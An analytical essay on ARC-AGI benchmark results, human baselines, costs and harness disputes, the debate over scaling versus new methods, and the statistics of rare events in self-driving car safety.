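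For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them. It refuses to publish official scores on the public games, and it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues put their own harness around existing Claude models and scored about 99%, but only on the public games (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A prizewinner in the contest's mid-2026 round told ARC Prize that results on the public games were a poor guide to leaderboard results.

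Astra earned its scores on 55 unpublished games, so the scores are much better evidence of learning than anything from the earlier versions. But the Foundation has to send the games through a company's servers to test that company's model, and it acknowledges a small risk that the games could leak. Developers have also known the format since a preview in July 2025, which gave them time to build similar games for training. Outsiders can't check whether the developer of a closed model did so.

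### What "100% human" means

The Foundation lists human scores of 98% on version 1 and 100% on version 2, and describes version 3 as 100% solvable by humans. These figures measure different things, and none is the score an average person would get.

The 98% is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains. In an independent test of ARC-AGI-1, 1,729 crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

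The 100% human score for version 2 means that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle solved some part of it. On the 120 puzzles used to score companies' models, the average person got about 53% or less. So GPT-5.2 roughly matched the average tester when it scored 52.9%, although on the leaderboard it appeared barely halfway to the human score.

Choosing puzzles this way also lets in some very hard ones by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still about a 26% chance that two or more of nine testers will solve it, which puts it in the test as "solvable by humans". However, the averages may understate what people can do. Testers had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, so they had a reason to skip anything that looked difficult.

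On version 3, the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who finished it. The Foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this because one lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people made 342 attempts at the public games and completed every level in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest.

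OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is consistent with the completion rate. If it's about right, GPT-6 Astra did better than a typical person, even with the standard harness and on harder games.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation adjusted its measure until it gave the answer it wanted. That seems too harsh. The Foundation published its scoring rules, and 48% against less than 1% is still an enormous gap. But the criticism is right that readers would naturally take "100%" for a normal human score, and it isn't one.

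*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a model can solve a task in as few moves as people do without having formed the same abstractions.

### What the scores cost

ARC Prize put o3's cost at $26 per puzzle for the 75.7% run and $4,560 for the 87.5% run, compared with about $5 to pay a person. A year later, GPT-5.2 scored its 52.9% on the harder version 2 for $1.90 per puzzle, and the winning contest entry scored 24% for 20 cents per puzzle. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

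Version 3 is still expensive for AI systems. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The 62.7% run cost more, about $475 per game. People received roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it. If they finish 42% of games, as on the public set, each completed game costs about $35, a tenth of the per-game cost of Astra's 99.9% run.

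None of this affects the official score, because the Foundation counts only moves. It does so for a good reason, since moves measure how much experience a player needs to learn a game. But a system has unlimited time to think before each move, while a person has 20 minutes for the whole game.

### Which harness is fair?

When version 3 came out, the Foundation gave every model the same short instruction to play and win, and no tools, because it worried that people would build their own understanding of the games into a harness and the model would get the credit. Early tests supported this concern. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

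In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official harness was severely limiting its model's performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Turning on the two memory settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Foundation now reports results with and without these settings.

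Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Astra had the adapter. She also notes that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter.

Her headline goes too far, though. With both models on the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. With its memory settings turned on, Sol got only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got 99.9% on the harder unpublished ones. The harness made a large difference, but no earlier OpenAI model had come close to 99.9% with a harness of this kind.

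The adapter seems better suited to testing whether AI systems can learn unfamiliar games as well as people do. The people in the Foundation's tests remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and wiping their memories each turn would not have made the test fairer. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, which were the Foundation's original worry. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it treats them all the same. It also hides less from outsiders, who can read a model's notes but not the private reasoning that the adapter preserves.

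### The unclaimed prize and version 4

Faisal reports that the $700,000 Grand Prize for version 3 is still unclaimed, and that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with a score of 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% doesn't qualify because contest entries must be open source and run without an internet connection.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. The test is meant to measure what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. In September, the Foundation said it was looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself.

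This may be a bigger change than the move from puzzles to games. So far, the Foundation has looked for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI systems can't, and Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when such tasks become impossible to create. Inventing something new is hard for most people too. If version 4 no longer uses tasks people find easy, such tasks may be running out, at least among small games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. Many things people do easily, such as driving on an unfamiliar road, don't fit that format.

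## Did larger scale produce those gains, or did new methods?

Developers scaled up pretraining enormously between 2020 and 2024, yet language models gained only five percentage points on version 1 of ARC-AGI. Scores rose sharply when models began to do more work on each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on version 1 without test-time adaptation. Test-time adaptation is any change a system makes in its approach to a task while working on it, through reasoning, notes or parameter updates.

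More pretraining was therefore not enough by itself. But it may have been necessary, and the methods developers added also use a great deal of computation, so people who agree on the scores can still disagree about whether scaling produced them.

### Written steps and checked answers

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do little to work out the rule if it has to start on the finished grid straight away. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can use each step to produce the next. It can guess a rule, try it on the first example, find a cell that doesn't fit, and guess again.

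ARC Prize (2025) compares this written reasoning to a program in ordinary language. A longer program lets the model explore and check more possibilities, whether or not the puzzle requires it. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro found the answer with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

A prompt can get a model to reason in steps, but reinforcement learning makes the model much better at it. The developer picks a problem whose answer a program can check and has the model write several solutions, for example eight. In one common method, the training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25. The algorithm then makes the steps in the right solutions more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the steps in the wrong ones less likely, with a weight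 of 0.25. A habit such as double-checking becomes more common without anyone having to demonstrate it, because solutions that include it pass more often.

If all eight solutions fail, though, they all match the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will get at least one success in about a third of its groups of eight. With a 0.1% chance, it will do so in fewer than one group in a hundred. This kind of training therefore depends on a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, and a modest improvement in pretraining could determine whether it works.

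ARC Prize argues that reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task if the pretrained model knows enough about the subject and a computer can verify the results. Results are easy to verify in puzzles and games with a definite way to win. ARC Prize finds the knowledge condition strange, because people can reason about things they know little about.

### Training on the test puzzle

Some systems go further and change their parameters for each puzzle. The puzzle about filling loops with yellow comes with three solved examples. A system can rotate and reflect each one into eight orientations, making 24 examples, and create many more by swapping colours consistently. The underlying rule stays the same. The system then hides the answer to one example, predicts it from the others, and adjusts its parameters after each error. After briefly training this way, it attempts the real question.

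*arc tiny transformer models* reports that a network with 50 million parameters solved 9% of the public ARC version 1 puzzles when it answered directly. With test-time training and 128 candidate answers drawn from altered copies of each puzzle, it solved 47.75%, though some of the increase came from pooling those candidates and allowing two attempts. A network almost nine times as large scored only 9.25% when it answered directly, but it had trained on about a quarter as much data.

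The NVARC team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with a system of this kind. The team generated synthetic puzzles, trained a four-billion-parameter model on them, and trained it again at test time. They combined it with parts of a much smaller network that improves its answer over repeated passes.

### Writing and testing programs

Another approach is to write a small program for each puzzle and run it on the solved examples. A wrong answer on any example shows that the program is incorrect, without the need for a separate checker. ARC Prize calls the cycle of proposing, testing and revising a "refinement loop". One contestant, Berman, had a system evolve its rules in ordinary language. Another, Pang, used Python and had the system build up a library of reusable code.

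Developers can put such a loop around an existing model without retraining it. A loop from Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on version 2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

A program can also fit every example and still be wrong. "Fill every loop" and "fill every loop that encloses more than one cell" give the same results if no example contains a loop around a single cell. Case and Danger's program AlexNot, which has no neural network, therefore scores candidate programs on simplicity as well as accuracy. It keeps many candidates at once, alters the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search.

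Case and Danger entered AlexNot in the 2026 contest together with NVARC's system from the year before. The two systems together scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, while NVARC had won with 24%. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but the result suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. AlexNot needs only about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The best entries of 2026 still scored far higher.

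### Remembering the last move

Memory matters much more in version 3 because a player learns how a game works over many moves. In July 2026, OpenAI measured how much memory matters by running GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two harnesses.

The official harness showed the model its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old messages.

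The two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. It spent less time reasoning before each move and kept to coherent strategies for longer. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The scoring formula squares a player's efficiency, so a model that uses 41% fewer moves can almost triple its score without finishing any more levels. Sol also got further than before in the game with six levels. Its parameters were the same in both runs, so neither a larger model nor better training can explain the difference.

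However, OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept and long conversations summarised. The official harness had put Sol in a situation it wasn't trained for, so some of the gain came from removing a handicap. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers a harness unfair if it was built for the benchmark, but he accepts general settings like these that every customer can use.

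### Small networks trained from scratch

Several small networks trained without any text score well above zero on version 1, so these methods are not limited to large pretrained models.

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 32% | 2% |
| Low-cost transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Vision ARC | 60.4% | 11.1% |

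(These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small gaps between them mean little.)

Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI without pretraining* describes the most extreme case, CompressARC. Its 76,000 parameters start at random values for each puzzle. It then spends about 20 minutes on a single graphics card looking for the most compact description of that puzzle, which it uses to fill in the missing grid. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a kind of scratchpad, and revises both up to 16 times. Vision ARC, from *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026), treats the grids as pictures and trains again at test time.

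ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score depended much more on repeated refinement of its answers, especially during training, than on its two linked modules, which people had credited for its performance. When researchers replaced the modules with an ordinary transformer, the network design behind most language models, the score hardly changed.

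*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* casts doubt on the importance of refinement too. It describes an ordinary transformer, trained in an hour and a half on one graphics card, that scored about as well as the Tiny Recursive Model without any recursion. The score fell to 24% when the transformer treated positions in the grid as points on one long line, and to 20% when it was trained on each puzzle separately. Doubling the layers from four to eight was among the changes that helped most, so scale also mattered.

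These results are good evidence that a system can solve many version 1 puzzles without training on internet text, but much weaker evidence about abstract reasoning in general. The networks do only grid puzzles, most were trained on other puzzles in the same format, and the best of them got only 11.1% on version 2.

### The dispute over scaling

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation see test-time reasoning as the breakthrough. The Foundation ranks it with the invention of the transformer, but thinks AGI still needs new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. In late 2025, it expected version 3 of its test to require new ideas as well. GPT-6 Astra passed that version less than a year later. Either the Foundation was wrong or OpenAI found new ideas, and we can't tell which from the score.

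Marcus argued in February 2025 that pure scaling had failed. His examples included Grok 3, which used 15 times as much computation as Grok 2 and still made mistakes in basic maths and spelling. He agreed that test-time reasoning was the next big thing, but thought it probably wouldn't be enough. Companies were demonstrating it on maths and code, where they could generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that the results would carry over to the open-ended real world.

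The record on ARC-AGI supports Marcus's claim about pretraining alone. His doubts about reasoning look weaker, since reasoning models later passed versions 2 and 3. But a computer can check a puzzle or a game just as it can check a sum, so those successes don't refute his point about the open-ended world.

Defenders of scaling reply that the newer methods mostly draw out what the model learned in pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' techniques are largely "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka (2026) similarly argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

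The strongest version of this reply is wrong, because the small networks show that test-time training can work without a large pretrained model. A weaker version holds up well, since reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and ARC Prize says that refinement loops around commercial models work only if the model knows the subject. The added methods also improve with more computation, as o3 did when it used 172 times as much on version 1.

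Pretraining has also kept improving. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code that they hadn't trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The number of tokens the models were effectively choosing among used to fall by about 2% a year, and now falls by about 14%.

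This is strong evidence that pretraining still produces gains, but weaker evidence that scale caused them. OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The test text also came from OpenAI's own code, so a training mix with more code could explain part of the fall.

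### How much progress came from better algorithms?

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than 40 times what Google used for PaLM in 2022.

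backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there adds that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the contribution of algorithms from outside the companies. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-5 is about 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as follows:

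C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra computation and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

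e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

A capability that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations one year would take about 10²⁵ the next. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year and would have gained about 0.3 with computation held fixed, so algorithms would account for a little over half of the progress.

The yearly saving could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold, mostly because the three Llama families give such different values of k. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates, of about threefold to fourfold a year. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of progress that comes from algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%, based on judgement rather than measurement.

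Calling b "algorithms" also gives algorithms too much credit, because b covers everything that training computation doesn't explain, including better data and test-time reasoning. If a model reasons for longer and scores higher, C rises while F stays the same, so the formula attributes the gain to algorithms even though the model used more computation. A defender of scaling would count at least some of that gain as scale.

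Ho and colleagues also found that progress almost doubled in speed from about April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. This is consistent with a new method changing the pace, although the turning point Ho and colleagues found came several months before reasoning models became widespread. Their method also detected acceleration in 38% of tests on simulated data that had none.

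Even with perfect data, we might not be able to divide the credit neatly, because some algorithms help more as scale grows, so the gain depends on both together. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In small experiments with about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to the transformer improved results as much as a sixfold increase in computation. At 10¹⁷ operations the switch matched a 28-fold increase, and the researchers extrapolated to about 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. A lab that had stayed at the smallest scale would have missed most of the benefit.

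Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is probably small if a company measures its progress every few months, because computation doesn't grow much between measurements. The distortion could be large over the whole period from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

Researchers also need computation to test ideas for better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. In this model, doubling the computation for experiments with the same staff would speed up progress by about 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but Kaplan likewise calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, while giving algorithms most of the credit.

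### What "current approaches" has to include

The argument that current approaches will bring further tipping points fails on abstract reasoning if those approaches include only larger pretraining runs. They must also include reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, reasoning at test time, and some way for a system to keep what it has worked out from one step to the next. Small contest systems also rely on updating their parameters during a test, but this looks optional because the big commercial models normally keep theirs fixed while they answer.

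Developers use all of these methods now, so it's fair to call them current. But if "current" also included whatever the labs invent next, the claim that current approaches are enough could never turn out to be false. Someone who predicted in 2020 that larger language models would solve Chollet's puzzles was right about the outcome but wrong about how it would happen. A forecast made today could be wrong in the same way.

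The methods also all need feedback. In a puzzle, it comes from the solved examples, and in a game, from the results of each move. Developers of self-driving cars have to find a comparable signal for situations that a car may meet once in millions of miles.

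## Why are rare events so hard for a self-driving car?

Almost all driving is routine. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports that an automated search for rare and challenging situations picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving searched. After people checked the results by hand, 0.03% of that driving remained.

Such figures depend on what counts as rare. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) puts night driving in the long tail because 88% of the scenes in its comparison dataset took place by day. Any developer can record more night driving, but preparing for situations that nobody thinks to look for is much harder.

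In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, so only their combination is new.

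Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, has many more examples. A student may wear a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. His team found that one early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks. Local customs matter too, such as Halloween or, in some cities, putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces.

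The list of possible driving situations is enormous because the features of a scene can combine in so many ways. If ten features, such as the weather and the type of road, could each take five values, there would be almost ten million combinations.

### More data helps, but slowly

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a very simple learner that shows what a long tail does. Rank the kinds of situation from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that the *i*-th has a probability *p*ᵢ proportional to

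i^−(1+a)

The smaller *a* is, the more of the total probability lies in rare kinds of situation. The learner only memorises, so it handles any kind it has encountered at least once and fails on every other kind.

After *n* examples, the learner's chance of failing on the next situation is the sum, over all kinds, of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The second factor is the chance that the kind was missing from all *n* examples, and the first is the chance that it turns up now. Hutter shows that for large *n* this sum shrinks in proportion to

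n^−a/(1+a)

The exponent is easiest to understand when *a* is 1. The *i*-th kind then has a probability of roughly 1/*i*². After *n* examples, the learner has probably met the kinds with a probability above 1/*n*, which are those ranked up to about √*n*. The probabilities of the remaining kinds add up to about 1/√*n*, so the learner fails about that often. Hutter's more exact figure is 0.886/√*n*, which gives a failure rate of about 0.9% after 10,000 examples and 0.09% after a million, so reducing failures tenfold takes a hundred times more data.

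| Value of *a* | Failure rate shrinks as | Extra data needed for ten times fewer failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^−0.67 | 32 times |
| 1 | n^−0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | n^−0.33 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1 | n^−0.09 | 100 billion times |

Progress is slow because there are always rarer kinds of situation left. If there were only 1,000 kinds, all equally common, the failure rate with n examples would fall as e^(−n/1000), and 10,000 examples would bring it down to about 0.005%.

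Nobody knows whether this formula fits real driving or, if it does, what value of *a* to use. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a similar formula fits the behaviour of both human-driven and automated cars in datasets from several continents, including rare and dangerous events. This makes a heavy tail more plausible, but the finding is about how vehicles behave, not how many kinds of situation they meet.

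### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, so each meets about 1,000 surprises, and the engineers fix every problem they see.

The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The fleet meets each kind about ten times during the test, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The test reveals only 1% of them, and after the engineers fix those, the fleet still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

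In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that the simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work if the tail is like the second fleet's. Both fleets have the same safety record at the end of the test, so the engineers can't tell from the number of failures which case they are in.

The number of one-offs can. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out how while breaking the German Enigma codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before is

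f₁/n

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once.

This works because we can treat each observation in the record as if it had come last. It would then have been new only if its kind appears once in the record. The share of observations for which this is true is *f*₁/*n*, and the next observation should be new about as often.

Koopman's first fleet would have almost no one-offs among its 1,000 surprises, so the estimate would be close to zero. The second would have about 990, so we should expect 99% of its future surprises to be new.

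Using the observed frequencies as probabilities would give everything unseen a probability of zero, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out. Software testers face the same problem when they feed random inputs to a program and find no errors. *STADS* (2018) shows that the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the remaining risk in that case. Good and Turing didn't work out how far off their estimate could be in a limited sample, but *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) describes a later result that adds a margin of error.

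The larger difficulty is deciding which events count as the same kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examined recordings from wearable motion sensors. The recordings fell into 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone, and 78 when also sorted by the sensor's tilt and how vigorous the movement was. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. Similarly, a car company will get a reassuring estimate if it puts all cyclists in one category, but almost every cyclist will be new if it separates them by clothing, luggage and the weather.

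### What adaptation is worth

So far, the learner has failed at everything new. A real driver copes with most new situations. If *U* is the share of situations that are new and *q* is the share of those that a car handles at first meeting, its failure rate is

U(1 − q)

This assumes that the car never fails in a familiar situation. Pal and colleagues use a more general version that allows for such failures.

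Suppose a car has learned from 10,000 situations in a world where *a* is 1. About 0.9% of the situations it meets will be new. If it can only memorise, it fails in all of them. If it copes with nine in ten new situations, by reasoning about them or by driving cautiously until they are clear, it fails in only 0.09% of all situations. The car that memorises would need a million examples to match this, so an ability to adapt can be worth a hundredfold increase in data.

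Coping with new situations is worth even more extra driving when the tail is heavier. If *a* were 0.5, coping with nine in ten new situations would reduce failures as much as a thousandfold increase in driving. Going from nine in ten to 99 in 100 would cut failures tenfold again. This is one way a tipping point could come about in self-driving, since a better response to unfamiliar situations could reduce failures more than any realistic amount of extra driving would.

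### What the simple model leaves out

Nobody has measured the "nine in ten" figure, and even a measured average could be misleading. A car might handle nearly every odd-looking vehicle and piece of litter but fail when a child does something unexpected. If it fails in only a tenth of new situations, but those include all the deadly ones, it will have a tenth as many failures and just as many deaths.

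The model also understates how hard learning is, because it assumes that one example is enough. Koopman warns that retraining a system on an edge case sometimes fails to fix the problem. He suspects that this is a weakness of end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from processing sensor data to controlling the car.

In another respect, the model is too pessimistic, because neural networks generalise. Hutter calls it "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason why errors fall the way they do. Generalisation can change the shape of the error curve as well as its height. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an S-shaped curve for artificial data built from layers of rules, with the steepest improvement once the learner has enough examples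 to infer the rules. Driving failures could drop quite suddenly if traffic has a similar structure, but the evidence for this comes from artificial data.

Finally, the model treats each situation as independent, but some rare events affect many cars at once. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, reports Koopman's example of a power cut that puts out all the traffic lights. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis handle it correctly, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time. Cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones.

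### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that rarity alone is enough to make learning hard, because almost all of the data contain very little information about the dangerous events. They don't see the shape of the tail as the essential problem.

Training usually adjusts a network's parameters based on an average over a batch of examples. Suppose one example in a million shows a dangerous situation and each batch has 1,000 examples. Then 999 batches in 1,000 contain no dangerous example. When one does appear, averaging it with 999 ordinary examples dilutes its effect.

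Liu and Feng express this as a theorem. They assume that ordinary examples teach the network nothing useful on average. These examples still add random noise to each update. If the share of dangerous examples is 10^(−r), the variance of the update is at least 10^r times what it would be if the algorithm ignored the ordinary examples. When one example in a million is dangerous, *r* is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof also assumes that dangerous examples don't call for larger changes than ordinary ones, which may be roughly true only early in training. Liu and Feng say they made these assumptions mainly to simplify the mathematics.

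Driving data are far too imbalanced for standard methods to handle. According to Liu and Feng, these methods usually cope with ratios below 1,000 to one, while safety-critical driving data often exceed a million to one. A developer could train only on the dangerous events, but they are hard to define and find, and a car produces fewer of them as it gets safer.

Near misses are more common than crashes. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that making better use of near misses in simulation data improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at the university's own facility.

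The shape of the tail matters, although Liu and Feng are right that a danger can be hard to learn even if it is the only one. Developers can stage a known rare danger on a test track or simulate it thousands of times, but as Koopman says, both methods test only things that somebody has thought of. Engineers might think of every kind of danger if there were 100, but they almost certainly wouldn't if there were 100,000.

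### Why safety is hard to prove

A developer that solved all of these problems would still have trouble proving it. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

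Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. If the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, *F* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and this chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, because more dangerous cars would be unlikely to get that far without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

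A good fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and even one five times safer would have about a 45% chance of at least one death.

Once deaths do occur, the distances become much longer. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers.

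| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

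Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure much sooner than deaths. But a car could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and still do worse in the rare situations that kill people. Detecting an improvement of only 5% in the fatality rate would require 215 billion miles of driving.

The calculation also assumes that nothing changes during the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) objected that every software update and every change on the roads may invalidate earlier experience. If a weekly update reset the count, a company would need about 65,000 cars driving day and night to cover 275 million miles before the next one. That is an extreme reading of the objection, since most updates leave most of a system unchanged, but it's hard to say how much of the old record still applies.

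The human benchmark has also changed, as the American fatality rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who agreed that the calculation assumes an unchanging system but defended its conclusion that it takes a long time to establish an acceptable level of safety if distance without an accident is the only evidence.

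Developers can also list hazardous scenarios and check that the car handles each one, which in principle reduces the number of miles needed. However, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, it may cost too much to discover enough of the unknown ones. A car could then pass every test on the list and still not be safe enough, because of hazards the list leaves out.

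### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described progress to Patel as a "march of nines" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. The next step is 99%, then 99.9%, and each nine takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there.

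Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. But such a ride can prove little. By the formula from the fatality calculation, ten miles without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of more than about one failure every four miles.

His account is an impression from experience, and he didn't say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else. Human drivers avoid a death on 99.9999989% of the miles they drive, which is almost eight nines. A system with three or four nines by that measure would be impressive to ride in but far less safe than a human driver.

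Equal work for each nine is also much better than Hutter's learner, which needs a hundred times as much data for each additional nine when *a* is 1. Both claims could be right if a team's work keeps multiplying the data it collects or improving what the car learns from each example. If the team only kept the same number of cars on the road, each nine would take far longer than the last.

Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because developers had to build perception and common sense from scratch. Models trained on large amounts of text and images now have some of both, so they might respond correctly when somebody waves a car down, even without training on that situation. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they can do without specific training. He said that language models are still fallible and have many gaps, and that he didn't think they generalise "completely out of the box".

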